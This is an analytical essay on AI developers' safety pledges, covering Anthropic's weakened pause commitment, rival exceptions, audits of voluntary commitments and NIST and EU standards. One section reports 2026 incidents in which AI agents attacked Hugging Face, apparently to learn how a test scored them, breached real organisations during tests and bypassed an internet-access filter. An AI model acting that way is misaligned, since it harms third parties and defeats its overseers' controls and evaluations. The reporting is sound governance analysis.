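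Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could fit two years of AI progress into one year. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are. Neither promise applies when a careful developer has a careless rival close behind, which is when a promise to pause would be hardest to keep.

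The new version added two kinds of publication. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for improving safeguards. Anthropic will grade itself on these goals but does not treat them as binding. Every three to six months, it must also publish a Risk Report explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. These reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, which can be dangerous before any public release.

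Anthropic has to arrange outside review of these reports only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewers will be experts with no financial interest in the company. They will see a nearly complete version of the report, and Anthropic will ask them to publish comments within 30 days.

The company kept the level-3 protections it had already built and dropped requirements that would have applied to later, more dangerous models. State and European lawmakers similarly removed or delayed duties that had not yet taken effect. In both cases, a promise about the future was easier to give up than a system already in operation.

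Anthropic has since revised the text four times, most recently in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. In April it added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, and gave the Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it required itself to disclose each redaction in a public report, as its previous report had already done. But it now guarantees the complete report to at least 200 employees rather than to all staff with regular clearance.

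The thresholds also changed. In February, a model met the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons if it could "significantly help" a capable team make one. Since May, it has had to substitute for scarce specialists the team would otherwise need to recruit, which sounds harder. But the weapon now only has to threaten damage comparable to that of COVID-19, whereas before the damage had to be far worse.

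| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Use interim measures; if those fail, withdraw the model or delete its weights | Delay in two situations; "strongly consider" a pause in others |
| If a rival takes greater risks | Keep the safeguards, except in an extreme emergency | May lower them, while admitting the risk and lobbying for regulation | May go ahead, with published reasons; the board and the Trust must approve if the comparison with rivals was decisive |
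| Outside checks | The Trust receives test results | A yearly review of whether the company followed its procedures | The yearly review, plus outside review of some Risk Reports |

### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. It wrote that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful would "set the pace" and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

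This argument does not fully explain the change, because the 2025 exception already covered a reckless rival. Anthropic also admitted that the situation "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the pause and used the exception if the situation did arise. Using the exception would have required Anthropic to tell the public how serious the danger had become.

Anthropic also might not be able to meet the later requirements at all. According to a RAND report the company cited, security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would likely need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky saw no way to reach the higher levels in time without a pause that might last years, or restrictions on the company's work with much the same effect. He expected such a pause to make Anthropic look alarmist while its rivals raised money and hired staff.

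He also argued that strict thresholds discouraged honesty. If a positive finding on a test for dangerous biological skills would stop the company's work for years, everyone who interprets an unclear result has a reason to read it as negative. Unclear results are common. Anthropic reported that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, which rules out a strong claim that they are safe but doesn't prove that they are dangerous. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the results come in.

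The company's record only partly supports this. In May 2025 it applied level 3 as a precaution, without being sure that its model needed it. This suggests that a strict threshold can work despite unclear evidence when the safeguards are practical to implement. The incentive to deny that a model had crossed a threshold would have been much stronger at the next levels, where the safeguards did not exist.

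Version 3.0 still gives Anthropic an incentive to avoid calling a model "highly capable", because the label can trigger an outside review or a delay. Anthropic both writes the definition and decides whether a model meets it, and it changed the definition in April and again in July. Having someone else decide would address the problem more directly, and Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually judge developers' arguments for safety. A company could give up that decision and still keep its promise to pause.

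### The broken promise

Many critics were angrier about the broken promise than about the new policy. One recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. Others say that people chose jobs partly because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who promised what and who relied on those promises. He also said that he had hoped such policies would lead to regulation, and that a voluntary pause had never been a main aim. He did wish the first RSP had seemed less like a unilateral commitment.

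The company's early statements support the critics. In announcing the policy, Anthropic wrote that the scheme "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind, and the RSP itself said explicitly, "we commit to pause". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to British government proposals, called the pause perhaps the "most notable aspect" of a policy the company was adopting "unilaterally". People who took these statements at face value read them correctly. Williams and Freund also find that the company failed to correct the impression that its promise was binding.

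It is harder to say how much protection was lost when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Williams and Freund already doubted that the company would keep it. They compare three options: keeping the promise and falling behind, keeping it and using the exception, or dropping it openly. They prefer the last, partly because the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its share of the risk was small. But even an unreliable promise can restrain a company somewhat, since breaking it during a crisis would attract far more attention than revising it beforehand.

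The critics also argue that breaking one promise weakens later ones, and the new Roadmap is vulnerable to this problem. Karnofsky expects the Roadmap to work because missing a public goal is embarrassing. Anthropic has said it will try not to make a goal easier just because it can't meet the original, but it dropped the pause partly because the higher safety levels were difficult to reach. Employees and journalists who remember that may still hold the company to its goals, but they have reason to check the results themselves.

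Some critics would have forgiven the change if Anthropic had used it to demand regulation. If competition prevents a company from behaving safely, the obvious remedy is a law that binds its competitors too. Williams and Freund thought the company's lobbying fell short of what its own reasoning implied. By November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking Congress for much more.

### OpenAI and Google

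In April 2025, OpenAI revised its frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, to say that it may adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

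An earlier OpenAI promise failed without being reworded. In July 2023 the company set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it, over four years, 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. In May 2024 both team leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said his team had been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received its promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for much smaller amounts.

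Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the commitment would have been smaller than many people thought, because the 20% applied to a fixed stock of computing power. If the company's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only about 1% of the total four years later. The promise would have lost most of its significance, though the company could still have claimed to keep it.

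In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google let the contract lapse and published a list of uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that broke international norms. It removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that companies and governments should work together on AI that "supports national security".

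The pledge had influential supporters in 2018, when Google badly needed its engineers and feared losing them. In 2024 the company dismissed about 50 people over protests against a contract with the Israeli government. The employees who had won the pledge, or their successors, could no longer do the company much harm if it broke the pledge. Some people also welcomed the change because they think democracies need good military AI, so the change's effect on safety is more open to dispute than the effect of OpenAI's missing computing power.

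### How comparisons with rivals lower a standard

The idea behind the exceptions for rivals is sensible, because one company's restraint protects fewer people once an equally dangerous model is on the market. A model's marginal risk is the danger it adds to what already exists, and a government deciding where to spend its effort would want to know it.

Risk can compound when several developers each use the comparison to justify a release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every developer may release a model if it adds no more than 10% to the risk already on the market. The first release raises the risk from 100 to 110. The next developer starts from 110 and raises it to 121. After ten releases the risk is about 260, although every developer has obeyed the rule. If they had all measured from the original 100, the first release would have used up the whole allowance.

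Safeguards can weaken in the same way, even if no company acts in bad faith. OpenAI promised to stay more protective than a careless rival, so the minimum it must meet falls whenever the rival becomes more careless. If OpenAI then relaxed its requirements, another company could cite OpenAI's new standard as a reason to relax its own.

Anthropic tried to prevent this in 2023 by leaving rivals out of the measurement, and part of that protection survives. In version 3.4, Anthropic still judges whether a model could replace scarce weapons specialists by comparing it with a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The company can therefore recognise that a model is dangerous in absolute terms, but it can still compare itself with its rivals when deciding whether to go ahead.

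Anthropic has made that second step somewhat harder. Its Risk Reports must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as risky. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on the comparison with competitors, it must describe what it knows about them and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major part, the board and the Trust must approve the report, which otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and the official responsible for the RSP.

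Karnofsky warned against a promise that Anthropic would pause whenever it lacked proof that its competitors were careful, because outsiders can hardly tell what safeguards another company uses or what its unreleased models can do. For the same reason, Anthropic should be wary of claiming that its own models add little to the risk.

### Companies that paused anyway

The events of 2026 suggest that a company may hold back even without a firm promise to do so. In April, Anthropic kept Mythos from the public because of its hacking skills, although version 3.0 had no threshold for cyberattacks. That summer, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work.

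According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI's agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations because of badly configured tests. For two weeks, OpenAI paused training meant to prepare its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

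OpenAI paused training again in September after an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on its internet access. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

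The old RSP would probably not have required Anthropic's pause. It tied pauses to capability thresholds and to safeguards against theft and misuse, but the problem that summer was that agents had reached systems they were supposed to leave alone. OpenAI's case is less clear because its Preparedness Framework calls for halting development at the "Critical" level until the company has specified suitable safeguards, and in early August OpenAI said it could not rule out that level for its next model, GPT-6 Astra. Its published policy may therefore have contributed to the decision.

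These pauses show that leading developers can stop some work for a few weeks, especially when their closest rival is having similar trouble. They are much weaker evidence about the pause that Anthropic gave up, which might have lasted years while competitors continued. The companies also stopped after their systems had attacked real targets, when carrying on could have brought lawsuits, regulation and public anger. The 2023 promise was meant to take effect before a dangerous model had hurt anyone.

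### Outside evaluators and the "Race to the Top"

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The White House Accord later that month encouraged similar steps. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

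Under version 3.0, Anthropic largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress, which Williams and Freund saw as a weakness. Embedded evaluators could fix it. OpenAI's summer incident illustrates what outsiders can find with enough access. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test scored them. A public summary of a model's test results would probably not have revealed that.

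Evaluators with access still have no power to stop anything, and a company that disliked their findings could easily end that access. But their presence would at least make it harder for the company to break its pledges quietly, provided that the evaluators can publish what they see.

Amodei presents voluntary steps like this as part of a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for staff, customers and good publicity pushes others to copy it. He does not mean a race to build safe AI before someone else builds an unsafe version. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of some practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He accepts that commercial pressure can also lower standards, but thinks the pressure to raise them is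 strong enough to counteract this.

Some evidence supports this. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted frontier safety policies after Anthropic, and Altman's promise came quickly. But Amodei's account of recruitment rests on his own experience, and he has an obvious interest in believing his company improves the industry. Companies can also imitate a retreat. Williams and Freund feared that others would cite version 3.0 as a reason to drop their own promises to pause, without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

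To set a good example, Anthropic may also have to stay near the front of AI development, which speeds up other developers. Amodei acknowledges this tension, but argues that a leading company can have more influence on others and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Some critics answer that a developer that keeps pace with a careless rival is no longer being careful. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right because they do not know how fast Anthropic's rivals would have moved without it.

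The RSP itself is a difficult case for the theory. Rivals copied the idea of a published policy, but Anthropic gave up the unilateral pause because it could not count on them to slow down too. To attract a few more engineers, a company may copy a practice that is easy to adopt, but it is much less likely to accept months of delay.

Amodei still considers a complete halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he believes the industry has to slow down. In his November essay, he asks for legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and create a way to govern the pace of the most advanced AI, so that a careful company would no longer have to slow down alone.

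## Audits of whether companies keep their pledges

OpenAI did not give its safety team the computing power it had promised, which outsiders learned only after insiders told Fortune. Such leaks are rare, so researchers who want to check many companies at once have to rely mainly on what the companies publish about themselves.

### Promises to the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI but not these commitments, which the companies had said they would follow until regulations covered the same issues.

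The three-page text gave no way to tell when a company had done enough, so Wang and colleagues split it into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, the companies had committed to "empowering trust and safety teams". A company earned a point for this if it named such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks, which only Google and Inflection did.

Two researchers scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors. A company got zero on an indicator if they found no adequate evidence that it had kept that part of its promise.

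The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Two extra months probably don't explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to comply. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better.

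| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking AI-made images and audio, or recording their origin | 92% |
| Reporting publicly what models can do and where they fail | 64% |
| Researching risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find dangers) | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
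| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 23% |

The paper's abstract gives a score of 17% for protecting model weights, while its results section gives 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, which has all three points in the detailed table but is listed in the text among the companies with none. On either count, at least ten companies published nothing that earned a point. Some of them may protect their weights well but prefer not to describe how. Secrecy is a less convincing reason for the low score on rewards for outsiders, because people won't submit reports for a reward they haven't heard of.

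The watermarking score is too high. Half of the companies did not make image or audio models, so most of them met that commitment without doing anything. Every company also earned a point for joining a forum on safety practices, because all 16 belonged to the US AI Safety Institute's consortium. Without the four watermarking indicators and the forum indicator, the average falls from 53% to 45%.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing private information with the government, through their testing agreements with the institute. Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed similar agreements in 2026, so a new audit would probably give both companies the point too. Companies could keep this promise more easily because the government had a body ready to receive the information. If the Trump administration had closed the institute, their scores might have fallen even if they were still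 just as willing to share.

### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. They promised to publish a policy on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), each company was supposed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not stay below them.

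This promise is easier to audit because it had a deadline and required a document that anyone could look for. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked the original signatories after the deadline passed on 10 February 2025. It found that six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. A company could meet every commitment and still have a mediocre policy. In its own announcement, The Midas Project (2025) gave no company more than a B-, Anthropic's grade, partly because the companies' risk thresholds were vague.

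By March, METR (2025) listed twelve published policies. Ten came from original signatories, which matches the Midas Project's count of companies that complied at least partly, and two came from Magic and Nvidia, which joined later. So about ten of the original 16 had probably published something by the deadline or within a few weeks of it, although xAI's first version was only a draft.

The number of signatories with a published frontier safety policy was still twelve out of twenty in December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's policy covered only AI that runs on its devices. Mistral and Zhipu, now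 called Z.ai, still had no published policy in June 2026, so the total is probably still close to twelve. Any large developer that publishes a policy now may be doing so because California has required it since January 2026.

All twenty companies had also agreed to stop development if they could not control the risk, but METR found conditions for halting it in just eight of the twelve policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the same twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria and gave them low scores. It concluded that the wording is often too vague to determine whether a company has kept its commitments. This vagueness weakens laws like California's, which require a developer to follow its own plan, because a plan without definite commitments is hard to violate.

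### Grades that rise and fall

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of an index that grades AI companies on safety. For the latest, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts reviewed evidence on nine companies, collected up to 3 June 2026. They graded each company in up to six areas, including risk assessment, governance and preparation for extreme risks, and the institute averaged their grades.

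| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score (A = 4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

In the first edition, in 2024, Anthropic got a C, five other companies got D+ or lower, and Meta failed, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post. The leading companies' grades have therefore risen since 2024, but four companies' grades fell between the two most recent editions.

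Those two editions are similar enough for a rough comparison. The institute kept 35 indicators and added two, on military use and on how companies respond to serious incidents. It also added Mistral and one new reviewer. But reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator, and not every reviewer grades every area, so small changes mean little. For example, OpenAI dropped from C+ to C, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02 points. If one reviewer had graded it a full letter higher in a single area, it would probably have kept its C+.

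Larger falls in grades can also be hard to interpret. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not answer the institute's survey, so reviewers had less information about it. They also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. Its lower grade could therefore reflect worse conduct, less disclosure, or both.

The grades do not reliably show whether companies keep their promises. The institute says Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, yet Anthropic's grade stayed the same and Meta's rose. Meta had published a more detailed safety policy, which counts in its favour even if the policy commits it to less. A company can also lose credit without breaking a promise, since one indicator is whether it has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. The institute campaigns on AI risk and chose the indicators itself, but outside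 experts did the grading.

The Future of Life Institute's index says Anthropic has put most of its safety policy into practice, but its evidence is Anthropic's own survey answer. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify such claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

### What happened to corporate climate targets

AI safety pledges are too recent to show how often companies keep promises over many years, but climate targets have a longer record. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 firms with targets for cutting their emissions by 2020. It found that 88 firms (about 8%) had missed their targets and that the targets of another 320 (31%) had disappeared. The remaining 633 (61%) presumably met theirs.

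Finnair's target was one of those that disappeared. When 2020 arrived, the airline's financial statements did not mention it, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Finnair had instead set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

The media covered only three of the 88 firms that missed their targets. Jiang and colleagues also found no significant reaction from investors and no significant change in the firms' environmental scores. Yet an earlier version of the study, *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, found that firms' media coverage and environmental scores had improved when they first reported setting the targets. One reason firms faced almost no penalty for missing them is that journalists relied heavily on what firms disclosed about their own results,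 according to a summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

Broken AI pledges probably attract more attention than missed climate targets, because a few famous companies make most of them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), for example, which covered the July index, opened with the weakened commitments. But a climate target usually has a number and an end date. Most AI safety pledges have neither, so a company could gradually abandon one without reaching a deadline that might prompt someone to check. The 61% may also overstate how reliably companies in general keep their pledges, since the pandemic cut travel and production in 2020 and could have helped some firms meet their targets.

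### What a compliance score leaves out

The emissions study shows that an audit's findings can depend heavily on how it counts targets that disappear without a reported result. Among firms with known results, 12% missed their targets. If every target that disappeared counts as a miss, the figure for all firms is 39%.

Wang and colleagues took the harsher approach and scored missing evidence as zero. They argued that this was fair because companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish. However, only one of the eight White House commitments was to report anything publicly. A company that guards its model weights well but publishes nothing about it gets the same score as one that leaves them unprotected. A company can also raise its score just by describing something it already does.

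Audits of this kind reward companies for making easy promises. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which also helps sell them. That point counts as much as the one for a programme to detect insiders who might steal the weights, which at most two companies earned. Vague promises are easy to keep too. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this problem and questioned whether commitments this broad mean much.

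None of these audits measures what a company would have done without its pledge. The early White House signatories may have scored well because companies that already took safety seriously were more willing to sign. Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once, after they had signed, so the scores can't show whether the companies improved after signing or kept up their efforts after Trump took office.

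The timing of the Seoul policies is better evidence that a pledge can change what companies do. METR's analysis in August 2024 covered three companies' policies. Twelve companies had published policies by March 2025, shortly after the deadline, and the total did not rise again that year. This pattern suggests that some companies wrote a policy because of the pledge and would otherwise have done so later or not at all. It is much weaker evidence that they changed how they build or release models.

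Auditors with access to a company's internal records could answer some of these questions. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that outsiders should check whether a company follows its own safety policy, and notes that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 have promised to commission such reviews. Reviewers with enough access would not have to count a company's silence about a pledge as a failure to keep it. But they would still be judging the company against a policy it can change. For example, they could not fault Anthropic today for breaking a promise to pause that it has dropped.

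## Technical standards and shared industry practices

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the safety policies published by eleven other companies stayed in place, as did the laws that now require such policies. Unlike a company's own pledge, a standard or practice with many users can't be canceled by one of them for the rest. It can still lose its effect if someone weakens the text or users stop following it.

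### The American risk framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. In a 2020 law, Congress told NIST to write it. The framework divides risk management into four functions. An organisation decides who is responsible for AI risks ("govern"), works out where a system could cause harm ("map"), tests for those harms ("measure") and acts on the results ("manage"). In July 2024 NIST added a profile that applies these functions to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The profile covers twelve risks, including help with biological weapons and false information.

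In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. Thirteen months later, NIST still had the 2023 text on its website, with a notice that a revision was in progress.

The deletions would affect some parts of the framework much more than others. Under "govern", for example, NIST asks organisations to prioritise workforce diversity when deciding who manages AI risk. Removing that would matter to people worried about discrimination, but it would leave the four functions and most of the advice on testing in place. The generative AI profile could lose more, because one of its twelve risks concerns false and misleading information. The White House's instruction does not cover the profile's section on weapons.

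NIST has kept building on the old version of the framework while it prepares the new one. Its December 2025 draft guide to AI and cybersecurity draws on the framework, according to Wilson Elser's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* (2026). In April 2026 NIST proposed another guide, for operators of critical infrastructure, on its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page. After Trump's order on "super intelligence", the agency retitled its main AI page *Super intelligence*, but at the end of September the page still listed the framework under its old name.

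The framework has support among businesses. In February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations asked the Commerce Department to preserve its "core structure and functions". ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) quotes their letter, which describes the framework as a "common language" and mentions companies that have "invested heavily in implementing it". These correspond to two of Pierson's sources of durability, coordination and set-up costs respectively. But the associations also praised the framework for being voluntary, so they might well oppose a law that made companies follow it.

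Federal agencies use the framework too. Schlenoff, a NIST official, said in a 2026 talk that NIST planned more guidance to help them apply it when carrying out the White House budget office's rules on AI. His slides quoted IBM, which had urged the government to keep using the framework to influence AI policy in allied countries. Governments in those countries may find a version edited to suit one American president less persuasive.

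State laws give NIST's AI Risk Management Framework some legal force, but legislatures can take that force away. Colorado's 2024 act named the framework as one benchmark for the risk-management programmes it required. Lawmakers removed that requirement in 2026, so the framework no longer served as a benchmark under the state's law, although NIST had not changed it.

Under Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can defend itself by showing that it substantially follows the "most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Referring to the latest version keeps the law in step with NIST's guidance, but it also lets federal officials change what counts as good practice in Texas without a vote by the state's legislators.

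### European standards arrived late

A European technical standard can have much more legal weight. The European Commission asks two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn a law's general duties into detailed instructions. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that after they publish a standard, the Commission checks it against the law and lists it in the EU's Official Journal if it complies. Regulators then presume that a company following the standard meets the matching duty, which is called a "presumption of conformity". A company may use another method, but it must show that the method satisfies the law.

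CEN and CENELEC were supposed to finish the AI Act standards by August 2025, but they told Euronews (2025) that spring that the work would run into 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an "exceptional package of measures", adopted in October 2025, which aims to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The two bodies assigned a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts and cut the number of stages before publication. Several members of the drafting committee warned that these shortcuts could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS.

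The first listing came in October 2026, and the Commission announced it on the 19th, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to keep its high-risk systems within the law. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that companies that follow it are presumed to comply with Article 17 of the AI Act. The standard does not replace the other duties of makers of high-risk systems, such as managing risks and checking training data.

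European legislators cited the late standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties. They set fixed new start dates instead of tying them to when the standards were ready, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out. This prevents the standards bodies from delaying the law indefinitely by missing deadlines. But if the remaining standards are late again, companies will have the same argument for postponement in 2027 that they had in 2026.

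Finished standards will probably be harder to remove, since companies will have organised their work around them. This would be unfortunate if a standard proved weak, because the presumption of conformity would protect companies that did only what it required. It therefore matters a great deal who writes the standards, and outsiders find it hard to follow the drafting. On 27 November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the EU's ombudswoman, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

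### How the frontier safety policy spread

Frontier safety policies went from one company's experiment to a legal requirement in less than three years. When Anthropic rewrote its RSP in February 2026, it said that the original had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies "within a few months", and that the principles behind such policies had helped inform SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice.

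The dates support the claim best for OpenAI, which announced in October 2023 that it was working on such a policy and published a first version in December. Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic and days before the Seoul summit. For most other companies, the Seoul deadline explains the timing better than Anthropic's example does.

Even OpenAI had reasons to act besides Anthropic's example. METR introduced the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, before any company had one, so people outside Anthropic were already promoting it. That autumn, before its summit at Bletchley Park, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, including on "responsible capability scaling". Anthropic showed that a company could adopt such a policy and stay in business, which probably made the government's request easier to accept.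 If Anthropic had refused, another developer might have gone first a few months later.

Lawmakers in the European Union and California would very likely have imposed some duty on developers without Anthropic's help. The EU had been working on its AI Act since 2021, and in December 2023 its negotiators agreed that developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce severe risks. Anthropic's policy was then three months old and had never been tested with a dangerous model. In California, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024.

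Companies had more influence on the form of the duty. California requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own plan, which is close to what Anthropic had done voluntarily. The legislature could instead have set the danger thresholds itself or required a licence. Requiring developers to write their own plans made the duty easier to enact, because the leading ones had already written most of theirs, but it also let them decide what the plans would contain.

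### What the policies lost on the way

In December 2025, METR checked the twelve published policies for nine elements. All twelve companies described some form of oversight and explained how they would update their policies. Eleven promised to protect model weights. Only nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, although thresholds were the core of the original idea. Only seven said they would try to bring out a model's full abilities during testing, and a dangerous model can look harmless if testers do not try hard enough.

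Six of the twelve policies, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, contain all nine elements. Cohere's contains just four. The threats it lists include malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, which are serious but not the catastrophes that METR and Anthropic had in mind. xAI included numerical thresholds, but wrote only that it "may utilize" them. The original practice therefore spread less than the number of companies with a policy suggests.

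The laws changed the content again.

| Element | Company policies, December 2025 (METR) | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger thresholds | 9 of 12 | The developer must describe how it sets and assesses them | Measurable levels of risk, at least one of which the model has not reached |
| Stopping development | 8 of 12 | No duty to stop, unless the developer's own plan contains one | The developer goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable |
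| Protecting model weights | 11 of 12 | The developer must describe its security for unreleased weights | The developer must set a security goal that names the attackers it covers |
| Oversight inside the company | 12 of 12, in some form | The developer must describe its internal governance | Four defined responsibilities, with staff and money for each |

The European code is stricter than the Californian law in most of these respects. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A developer must state in its safety framework who holds each one, and must give those people enough information, computing power and money. But the code binds only developers that sign it, and Meta refused. Developers that don't sign must still show the Commission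 by other means that they comply with the AI Act.

California's approach also gives developers a reason to leave a promise to pause out of their SB 53 plans, because they can be fined for breaking it if they include it. Anthropic dropped its pause promise less than two months after SB 53 took effect. However, it gave other reasons, and it handles legal requirements in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so the law may not have influenced the decision.

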